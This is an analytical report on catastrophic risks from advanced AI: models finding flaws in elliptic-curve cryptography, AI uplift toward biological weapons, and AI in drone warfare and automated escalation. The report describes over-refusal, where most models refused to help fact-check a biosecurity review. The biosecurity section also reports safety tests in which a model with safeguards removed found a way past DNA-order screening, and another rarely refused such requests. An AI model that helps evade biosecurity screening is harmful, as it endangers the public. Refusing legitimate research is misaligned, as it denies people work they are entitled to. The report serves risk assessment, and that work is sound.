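That day, however, the NSA said in a joint statement with two other US agencies that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) suggests that both could be true if an attack is already possible but costs so much that few organizations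 could carry it out.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, soon confirmed the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat. This is useful confirmation from outside the companies and the US government, though it isn't clear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves.

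The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI followed on December 5. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately in recent months, and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They didn't say how much of the work the models had done without human help, so the case shows that people with advanced AI can make such discoveries, but not that the AI could have made them alone.

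### Why bitcoin reacted first

Bitcoin is unusually exposed to an attack on signatures, because owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures and no bank can reverse a theft. An attacker who could derive private keys from public keys would need nothing else to steal from many of the oldest wallets, since their public keys are already on a ledger that anyone can download. An attacker who wanted to read someone's private messages would also have to obtain a recording of them.

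*Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by December 3. Hours after the US warning, four wallets inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to a more secure type of address, according to a CoinDesk report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Each transfer was worth about $2 million at that week's prices. The Rupture Brief reports that on December 5 bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

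The companies didn't disclose in their statement whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin's mathematics, so the fall is evidence of what traders feared but a poor guide to whether anyone can steal bitcoins. The researcher Justin Drake, whom Cook quotes, told people with less than $10 million that they didn't need to do anything. Even traders who agreed with him had reason to sell, because an asset that someone might be able to steal in five years is worth less today.

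### Which encryption the findings affect

As of December 6, neither the companies nor the governments had named an affected algorithm. They had confirmed only that the weaknesses affect some cryptography in current use, but not the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards.

The companies also said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's November 30 papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Many people had confused the two. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says outside cryptographers judged the lattice results interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

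Most public speculation concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, especially P-256, which much of the internet uses. The NSA's guidance listed algorithms for operators to look for, and the list covers these curves but not RSA or the larger P-384 curve. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably much weaker than experts had thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense, but that he didn't know the details. Cook repeats a rumor that a new method needs 2^(N/3) steps, the rate in the earlier illustration, and labels it speculation.

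These clues call for caution. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so a missing name doesn't mean an algorithm is insecure. In a timeline compiled by int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi goes further, noting that the NSA dropped P-256 from its own list a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new attack.

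Google's actions are more informative. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. Sites that depend on these keys will need new certificates, or visitors will see a full-page warning. Google wouldn't cause this much trouble lightly, but it cited "increased urgency", not a specific attack, so it may only be taking precautions.

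The evidence about RSA is more mixed. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. But the *Financial Times* reported that the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a common version (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Prince may have meant only that organizations should replace both, which they have to do anyway because of quantum computers. The best guess from the public evidence is a partial weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, but the details matter too much to rely on that guess. For example, an attack that needed thousands of signatures from one device would be much less dangerous than one that needed only a public key.

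### Why switching takes years

Post-quantum standards already exist, but before switching to them an organization has to find every place where it uses the old ones. These include websites, staff badges, backup systems, factory equipment and products from suppliers. Both ends of a connection have to use the same method, so a bank can't drop the old one until its customers' devices support the new one. Some equipment also lacks the memory or processing power for the new methods. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest signature under ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420.

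Encrypted conversations are easier to protect than signatures. Many browsers and servers already support a hybrid method that combines an old key exchange with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now accepts them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of how much the agency wants people to hurry.

Upgrading signatures takes longer because one weak authority puts every website at risk. If a browser trusts 100 authorities and 99 have switched, an attacker can break the last one's key and forge a certificate for any bank. Users are safe only once the browser stops trusting the last vulnerable key, but if it does so too early, it cuts off legitimate websites.

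An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Suppose a hospital sends records in 2027 that should stay private for 30 years, and an attacker stores them. If an affordable attack appears in 2037, the attacker can read the records 20 years too early. Switching encryption in 2031 would protect only the records the hospital sends afterwards. Forging a signature, by contrast, only helps an attacker while someone still accepts the old key, so experts generally advise organizations to protect private data first.

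US plans already followed the same order before the December warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order set deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures on the most important systems, and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. NIST (2026) has since told organizations to speed up, and Soghoian reports that the agency plans to publish an earlier schedule for retiring the old standards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

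Replacing encryption too quickly is also dangerous, because a mistake in a payment network's new encryption could stop payments just as an attack would. Soghoian fears a repeat of the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. It is probably best to protect long-lived secrets and the most important signing keys immediately, and to test everything else before changing it.

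### What to disclose about a mathematical attack

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker, wait for a patch and then publish the details. A mathematical weakness has no single maker who can fix it, and the repair can take a decade. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

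Even naming the weak algorithm could help an attacker, because a mathematician who knows that a problem has a solution can search with more confidence, and an AI company can spend more computing power on it. But organizations that don't know which algorithm is weak can't tell what to replace first. Soghoian argues that the silence has caused panic and says experts who know more have had to promise secrecy.

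The government also appears to have tried to slow the research itself. According to Faisal, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and limit future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed this. int08h cites a separate report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". (Such arrangements also give a few companies and officials private control over important knowledge.)

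The companies argue that testing should continue because early discovery gives defenders time and because other laboratories are making progress too. The second argument is persuasive, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months and a third could plausibly do the same, although the two companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. Withholding the methods makes sense while people replace their keys, but planning on the secret lasting until 2035 would be unwise.

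### If the circumstances had been worse

So far, the consequences fall well short of a large upheaval. The known effects are a fall in the price of bitcoin, considerable confusion and a more expensive migration. It helped that the companies that found the weaknesses reported them, that replacement standards already existed, and that there was apparently no cheap attack.

An intelligence agency that made the same discovery might have kept it secret and read foreign messages for years. Britain kept its wartime success against the German Enigma cipher secret until the 1970s. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the new weaknesses, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer. He adds that the US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks. Criminals who used the discovery would be easier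 to detect, because their victims would notice missing money.

Without replacement standards, the delay would have been much longer. NIST invited proposals in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. It was preparing for quantum computers, but the work happened to help against this threat too. If the weakness were only partial, organizations could use longer keys in the meantime. If someone found a fast method that worked at any key length, people would have to agree on keys in some other way, such as by courier. That might work for banks and armies, but not for a shopper visiting a new website.

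The replacements could fail too, since nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. Anthropic said its November results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. Hybrids offer some protection against such a surprise, unless both halves fail. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness now depends on being able to swap algorithms quickly rather than on trusting any one of them.

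A cheap attack that became public before the switch would be the most dangerous. If breaking a key cost $50 instead of $100 million, ordinary criminals could impersonate banks and empty bitcoin wallets. They could also forge software updates. This would make recovery much harder, because companies normally send repairs as updates, and phones could not reliably tell real updates from fake ones. Companies might have to turn off automatic updates and online payments until they could deliver new keys by a route they trusted. If that took weeks across a whole country, it would be a large upheaval, even though the AI had supplied only the mathematics.

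## Biological weapons and the need for hands-on skill

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin used deliberately to cause harm. A contagious one could clearly cause a large upheaval, since Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people and closed schools and borders for months. Making a biological weapon takes weeks or months of physical work, whereas breaking encryption takes only mathematics and computers. AI can explain laboratory work much better than it can do it, so the danger depends partly on how much a person can learn from explanations alone.

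### Models that advise and models that design

Language models answer questions and help people plan. Biological design models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and propose new sequences with properties the user wants. In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models would mainly let more people attempt an attack, while design models might let a skilled group make something worse than any natural pathogen.

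The best public measure of AI's ability to design viruses comes from viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model called Evo to write complete genomes for such viruses. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This was an advance, but they started from one of the smallest and best-understood viruses known, and they had to test the designs in a laboratory to find the ones that worked. Designing a virus to spread among people would be much harder, partly because no laboratory test can reliably show that a virus would do so.

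Language models can now operate some of these specialized tools. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released to selected organizations in June 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model did better than any other on every protein-design task it did not refuse. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering 82% of the original performance on average. Withholding a dangerous design model may therefore offer little protection if its developer publishes a detailed paper about it.

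AI models still seem weak at coming up with original ideas. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), a data scientist quotes OpenAI's account of a test by two leading experts in pandemic science. The experts tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those an attacker without specialized knowledge might write. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. An expert who guided the model closely might get more from it.

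### Where physical work still protects

The path from an idea to an attack has roughly five stages.

| Stage | What AI could add | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explanations, comparison of options, error checking | Intent, and the judgment to notice bad advice |
| Acquisition | General advice | Money, materials, equipment, and a way past suppliers' checks |
| Laboratory work | Instructions and help when something fails | Trained hands, time and a working laboratory |
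| Production | Help with finding faults | Equipment, consistent results and protection from infection |
| Release | General advice | Someone willing to do it |

This is the clearest case of an attack with many weak links. An attacker has to get through every stage, so perfect help at one adds little for someone who would fail at the others. AI's weakness at physical tasks gives the most protection at the third and fourth stages. The protection is less complete for a contagious agent, because infected people would do the spreading that would otherwise require large-scale production.

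### Tests of practical knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and several partners published in 2025, covers problems that come up in real virology laboratories but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and test-takers get credit only if they identify all the true ones and no false ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet. eWeek reports that they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

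Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the same test to people without a scientific background. The newest result is from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI | 28% |
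| o3 alone (2025) | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone (June 2026) | 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone (November 2026) | 61% |

The scoring exaggerates the gap in knowledge. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets all five right on 22% of questions, while someone who does so 91% of the time gets all five right on about 62%. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra also excludes questions the model refused and comes from a version with some safeguards switched off.

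In the novice study, AI helped on seven of eight sets of tasks, and average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. But only ten people answered the written tests. They often did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they didn't always know which of its answers to trust.

Developers' own trials also rely mostly on written work. In January 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answer questions about biological threats. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Newer trials show larger gains. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders judged none of their plans fully workable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company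 applied stricter biological safeguards to that product as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave half access to the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual biological safety filters. The others could use only the internet. Both groups worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

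Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, which 69% of people managed with it and 55% without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

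With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't have reliably detected a moderate benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The clearest finding is that the work was harder than experts and professional forecasters expected. They had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

The failure of 144 people is reassuring, particularly because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. Even the nine who finished did each task separately, so they had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. But the sessions added up to only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could spend a year.

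### How high scores and low success can both be right

A test question already describes the problem in an expert's vocabulary. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and then carry out that advice correctly. Experts can do all three and can usually recognize a wrong answer, so a test written by experts is probably a better measure of how useful AI would be to experts than to novices.

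Some failures that looked like poor lab skills were the AI's mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed one task from the Active Site trial. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose which materials to combine, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which raises the success rate to 41%.

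That figure may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly were probably more careful than the rest. Even so, it suggests that hands-on skill was less of a barrier than the first analysis implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore show more uplift, though nobody had published such a repeat by early December 2026.

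### What would close the gap

AI might help more with hands-on work if it demonstrated techniques better. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it. Two-fifths of the participants given AI never showed it a picture of their work. An assistant that watched through a camera and corrected errors as they happened might help much more, and Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality as one way to build it.

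Automated laboratories could remove much of the manual work. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, two models wrote correct code for a laboratory robot in all ten attempts. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it found a way to make a protein 40% more cheaply. OpenAI has since tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could run several weeks of harmless genetic work, but only in a simulation that assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. Such facilities are expensive, and their owners can check what customers ask the machines to do, so a lone attacker would struggle to use them unless those checks failed.

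The simplest way to close the gap is for the user to be skilled already. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them meaningful help with sensitive work, although they still had to make up for its poor judgment. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The cases don't establish that anyone intended an attack, but laboratory technique was probably not the main obstacle for these scientists. The evidence is weakest for skilled users, who may matter most, because no large public trial has measured how much AI helps them in a real laboratory.

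### The argument over practical know-how

Skeptics argue that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has always been tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment that are hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has documented how even government programs struggled to pass on their own specialists' know-how. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, many scientists think existing controls are sufficient.

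Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills, which many people already have, since American universities award about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year.

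But most of those graduates had teachers, while the people in the Active Site trial worked alone and mostly failed. The disagreement is about whether AI can replace a teacher, and models from mid-2025 did so only partly. Know-how is probably still a serious barrier for a lone novice, but it gives little protection against a trained biologist. The FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

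The other reply to skeptics is that one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if nearly everyone fails. Suppose 100 people try each year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.1%, or about 5% over 50 years. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed and led ten times as many people to try, the yearly risk would be 1.4%, or about 50% over 50 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But trials such as Active Site's measure only how often people succeed when asked to try, so they could miss most of an increase like this.

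### Screening, safeguards and faster responses

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening is a good defense because an attacker may need physical DNA, which no AI can supply. But not every company screens its orders, and Gounder points to gaps in the American rules. AI design models can also propose proteins that do the same job as a dangerous one but have sequences that screening software may not recognize. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that existing tools had missed some of these redesigned proteins. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

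Language models might help people evade screening too. With its safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol found a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio considered the method inconvenient to use in practice. The version intended for release refused the task. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off refused only 2% of similar requests, but OpenAI raised the refusal rate to 100% after SecureBio reported the problem.

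The models' own safeguards are uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) adds that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of participants gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty, though this may be partly because many of the questions weren't openly hazardous. Stricter refusals also hinder legitimate work. Turner reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that nearly every model he tried refused to help fact-check a review of biosecurity research.

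Someone who downloads a model can remove these safeguards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 38.6% on the virology test in 2025, according to eWeek, well above the experts' average. Limits on data may last longer for design models. Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes data as a critical bottleneck for AI in biology, so keeping the most sensitive new measurements private could slow dangerous uses. But someone with enough skill could still train a downloaded model on data that is already public.

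Faster detection would help whether or not AI played a part in an attack. If infections double every five days, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about 4,100 new infections a day after 60 days, but about 260 after 40. Finding it 20 days earlier therefore leaves one-sixteenth as many people to trace and treat, provided governments act on the warning.

AI could speed up vaccine design, but design is rarely the slowest step. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Nearly all of the delay came from trials and manufacturing, the kinds of physical work that AI does least well. Countries can prepare for that delay by keeping factories ready and stockpiling good masks, which work even against an unidentified pathogen.

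## Drones, targeting and the speed of war

Armies already employ mechanics, drivers and planners, so even software that could only recognize tanks would be useful. But weapons have to be manufactured, so the gains also depend on factories, as well as on how the enemy responds.

### Military tasks that suit an uneven AI

Recognizing targets is probably the military task best suited to narrowly superhuman AI. Software compares a shape under a tree with thousands of labeled pictures of tanks and trucks, and developers can check its answers automatically, as they can in mathematics and programming. Guiding a weapon over its last few hundred meters is also a good fit. The software has to keep one object in the middle of the picture and steer toward it, and developers can quickly find out whether it works on a test range.

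Coordinating many cheap vehicles is harder for people than for computers. A pilot can fly one small drone well but not twenty, while software can divide twenty targets among twenty drones almost instantly and reassign them if some drones crash. Intelligence agencies also collect far more video and intercepted messages than analysts can look at. A system that finds the one useful minute in a thousand hours of video is valuable even if it can't reason about the war.

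People still have to bring batteries and ammunition to the front and repair what breaks. Drones can make a field deadly to cross, but armies still need soldiers to hold ground and people to run captured towns. Political judgment is even further from what AI learns through current training methods, because tests on a range can't show whether destroying a bridge is worth angering an ally, or when to accept a ceasefire.

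Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, shows how people and machines can divide the work. Ukraine said that 117 small drones, hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia, hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was closer to 20. According to Ukraine's security service, when drones lost their signal, AI helped them complete their routes. But people had spent a year and a half preparing the attack, and Ukraine said each drone had its own operator.

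### How numbers trade against quality

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers should matter in a battle where every unit can shoot at every enemy unit. Suppose one side has N₁ units, each of which destroys q₁ enemy units per hour, and the other has N₂ units that each destroy q₂. Their losses are then

dN₁/dt = −q₂N₂ and dN₂/dt = −q₁N₁

The quantity q₁N₁² − q₂N₂² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, because its rate of change is 2q₁N₁(−q₂N₂) − 2q₂N₂(−q₁N₁) = 0. The side that starts with the larger qN² still has units left when the other side has none. This result is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's fighting strength is its quality times the square of its number of units. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it suffers over more units.

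For example, 100 drones with a quality of 9 have a strength of 9 × 100² = 90,000. A force of 300 drones with a quality of 1 has the same strength, 1 × 300², so the two forces would destroy each other. With 400 of the lower-quality drones, the strength would be 160,000, and about 265 of them would survive, because 265² is roughly the difference of 70,000. On this arithmetic, a drone that costs three times as much has to be nine times as good to be worth buying.

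The law assumes that survivors switch to new targets immediately, that nobody sends reinforcements and that a unit can keep fighting after destroying a target. The last assumption fails for most small attack drones in Ukraine, which explode when they hit, so the number of hits is the number of drones times the share that hit, as in this comparison.

| Force | Strength under the square law | Expected hits if each drone attacks once |
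|---|---|---|
| 100 drones with a 90% hit rate | 90,000 | 90 |
| 300 drones with a 10% hit rate | 90,000 | 30 |
| 900 drones with a 10% hit rate | 810,000 | 90 |

A side needs nine times as many single-use drones to offset an opponent's ninefold advantage in quality, so better guidance is worth much more than the square law implies.

Numbers also matter less when the enemy is hidden, or when the front is so narrow that only some units can fight. And if every drone runs the same software, one good countermeasure could make the whole fleet almost useless. The square law fits American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 well, but it fits daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes poorly. So although the law is a good reason to take cheap drones seriously, it doesn't reliably predict who will win.

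### What drones have done in Ukraine

Ukrainian figures show that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October, about a thousand a day (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). In September, Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded and attributed 32,739, about 70%, to drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, put drones' share of strikes, rather than casualties, at over 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

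These numbers come from one side in the war. Ukraine's Defense Ministry says it has video of every hit, which is better evidence than exists for most wartime claims. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to film drone strikes carefully and perhaps to claim doubtful ones. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research group, estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment. That is a different measure, but it makes a share of around 70% believable.

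The effect of drones on tactics is easier to see. Rushton reports that the area in which drones can kill reaches 20 kilometers, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Advancing is dangerous for both sides because both have drones, and this may have prolonged the war.

People still fly most of these drones by watching video from an onboard camera. The 70% therefore reflects what cheap motors, cameras and radios can do much more than what AI can do.

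AI matters more when the enemy jams the radio link between pilot and drone. RUSI found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. With automated guidance, the pilot picks a target from a distance and the software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research group, reported in March 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Taking the midpoint of each range, that reduces the number of drones an army uses per hit from about seven to about 1.3.

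Bondar's figures don't come from a controlled trial, and pilots may save the better drones for easier targets. Even if the true gain is half as large, it would still help more than doubling drone production would. The software is useful because it keeps working when the pilot can't. A good pilot with a clear signal can do what the software does, so it isn't superhuman in any interesting sense.

Jamming also has a simpler solution that needs no AI. Both armies use drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed by radio. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag. Autonomy has a clearer advantage at long range or when there are too few pilots. A drone that can't contact anyone has to abandon its attack or choose a target by itself, so heavy jamming pushes armies toward letting it choose.

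### Systems that propose targets

The US military used AI more extensively in the US-Israeli war on Iran than in any earlier war, according to the South China Morning Post. Its tools included the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, which analyzed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. The system's use doesn't show how often its recommendations were wrong or how often officers noticed the errors.

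In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants during Israel's war in Gaza. The officers said that about 10% of its identifications were wrong and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts were required to examine each target independently.

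Even an accurate system can produce many false targets when real ones are rare. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. If it recognizes 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military, it flags 95 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones. Checking all 194 would take an officer about 32 hours at ten minutes each, or just over an hour at 20 seconds each.

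The check is then the step that slows the attack, and commanders under pressure will want to shorten it. If they do, a person still approves every strike but may no longer catch many mistakes. Faster target selection can therefore increase the harm to civilians without making the army much more likely to win.

### When machines respond to machines

An army that waits for a person to approve each response may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to automate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons raise tensions between opponents and make escalation more likely. A mistake could spread between two automated systems before anyone can stop it.

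Suppose a drone mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and fires. If each side's software responds with 20% more force than it has just detected, the response after 20 exchanges is 38 times as strong as the first. At three seconds per exchange, this takes one minute. If officers considered each exchange for half an hour, the same escalation would take ten hours, which would give the two sides time to contact each other. But if each response were 20% weaker than the last, the force used would fall to about 1% of its original level after 20 exchanges. Automation is therefore most dangerous when the software also tends to escalate.

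Writers on accidental war often compare this danger with the stock-market crash of May 6, 2010. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, calls the military version a "flash war". According to the official American investigation, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when an investment firm started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the value of large American companies. Traders were already nervous. The firm's computer program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

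Other firms' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though few new buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% for the day at its lowest point. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, prices steadied, and the market recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes.

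Investigators and economists still disagree about how much each trader contributed. But the programs each worked as designed and together produced a result that none of their owners wanted.

Rapid escalation in a war would in some ways be worse than the 2010 flash crash. An exchange could pause the market because all the traders used it, but no one could pause two armies. Nor could anyone cancel a missile strike the way the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. And a sudden attack gives the other side a reason to fight back, whereas a sudden fall in prices attracts buyers looking for a bargain.

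In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Computers can trade thousands of times a second, but aircraft and drones take minutes or hours to arrive, and armies run out of them. Rival militaries also don't connect their weapons through a shared market, and a government can require a person's approval for anything beyond self-defense. The comparison seems strongest for cyberattacks and air defense, where seconds matter, and weakest for an invasion, which takes weeks of preparation.

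In a 2020 wargame at RAND, an American policy research organization, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. A wargame's outcome depends on its rules and players, so this one shows that such escalation can happen but not how likely it is. Partly automated weapons have also made fatal mistakes in combat, even with a person involved in the decision. In March 2003, an American Patriot system classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile, and its crew, who had very little time to decide, shot it down, killing both men aboard.

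### Whether AI could produce a decisive weapon

The dangers so far come from many weapons used quickly, but RAND has also asked whether AI could suddenly give one country a single weapon that decides a war. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, raised the possibility of such a "wonder weapon" with a US Senate subcommittee. His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defenses that the enemy couldn't strike back in kind. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, adds the example of a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out, and notes that no such weapons existed at the time.

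Production is one obstacle. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025. A country that invented a much better drone and could build 100,000 a month would need nearly four years to make that many, and its enemies would see the drone in use long before then. But an army can load better software onto drones it already has, so a breakthrough in guidance could spread through a large fleet in weeks if the drones had suitable cameras and chips.

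The enemy would also respond. Russia and Ukraine have adapted to drones with jammers, nets over roads, cable-guided drones and drones that hunt other drones. A cyber weapon needs no factory, but a defender who finds the flaw it exploits can repair it. Rivals may also develop the same skill, as OpenAI did within about a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. A short lead could still be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its advantage soon has a reason to use it.

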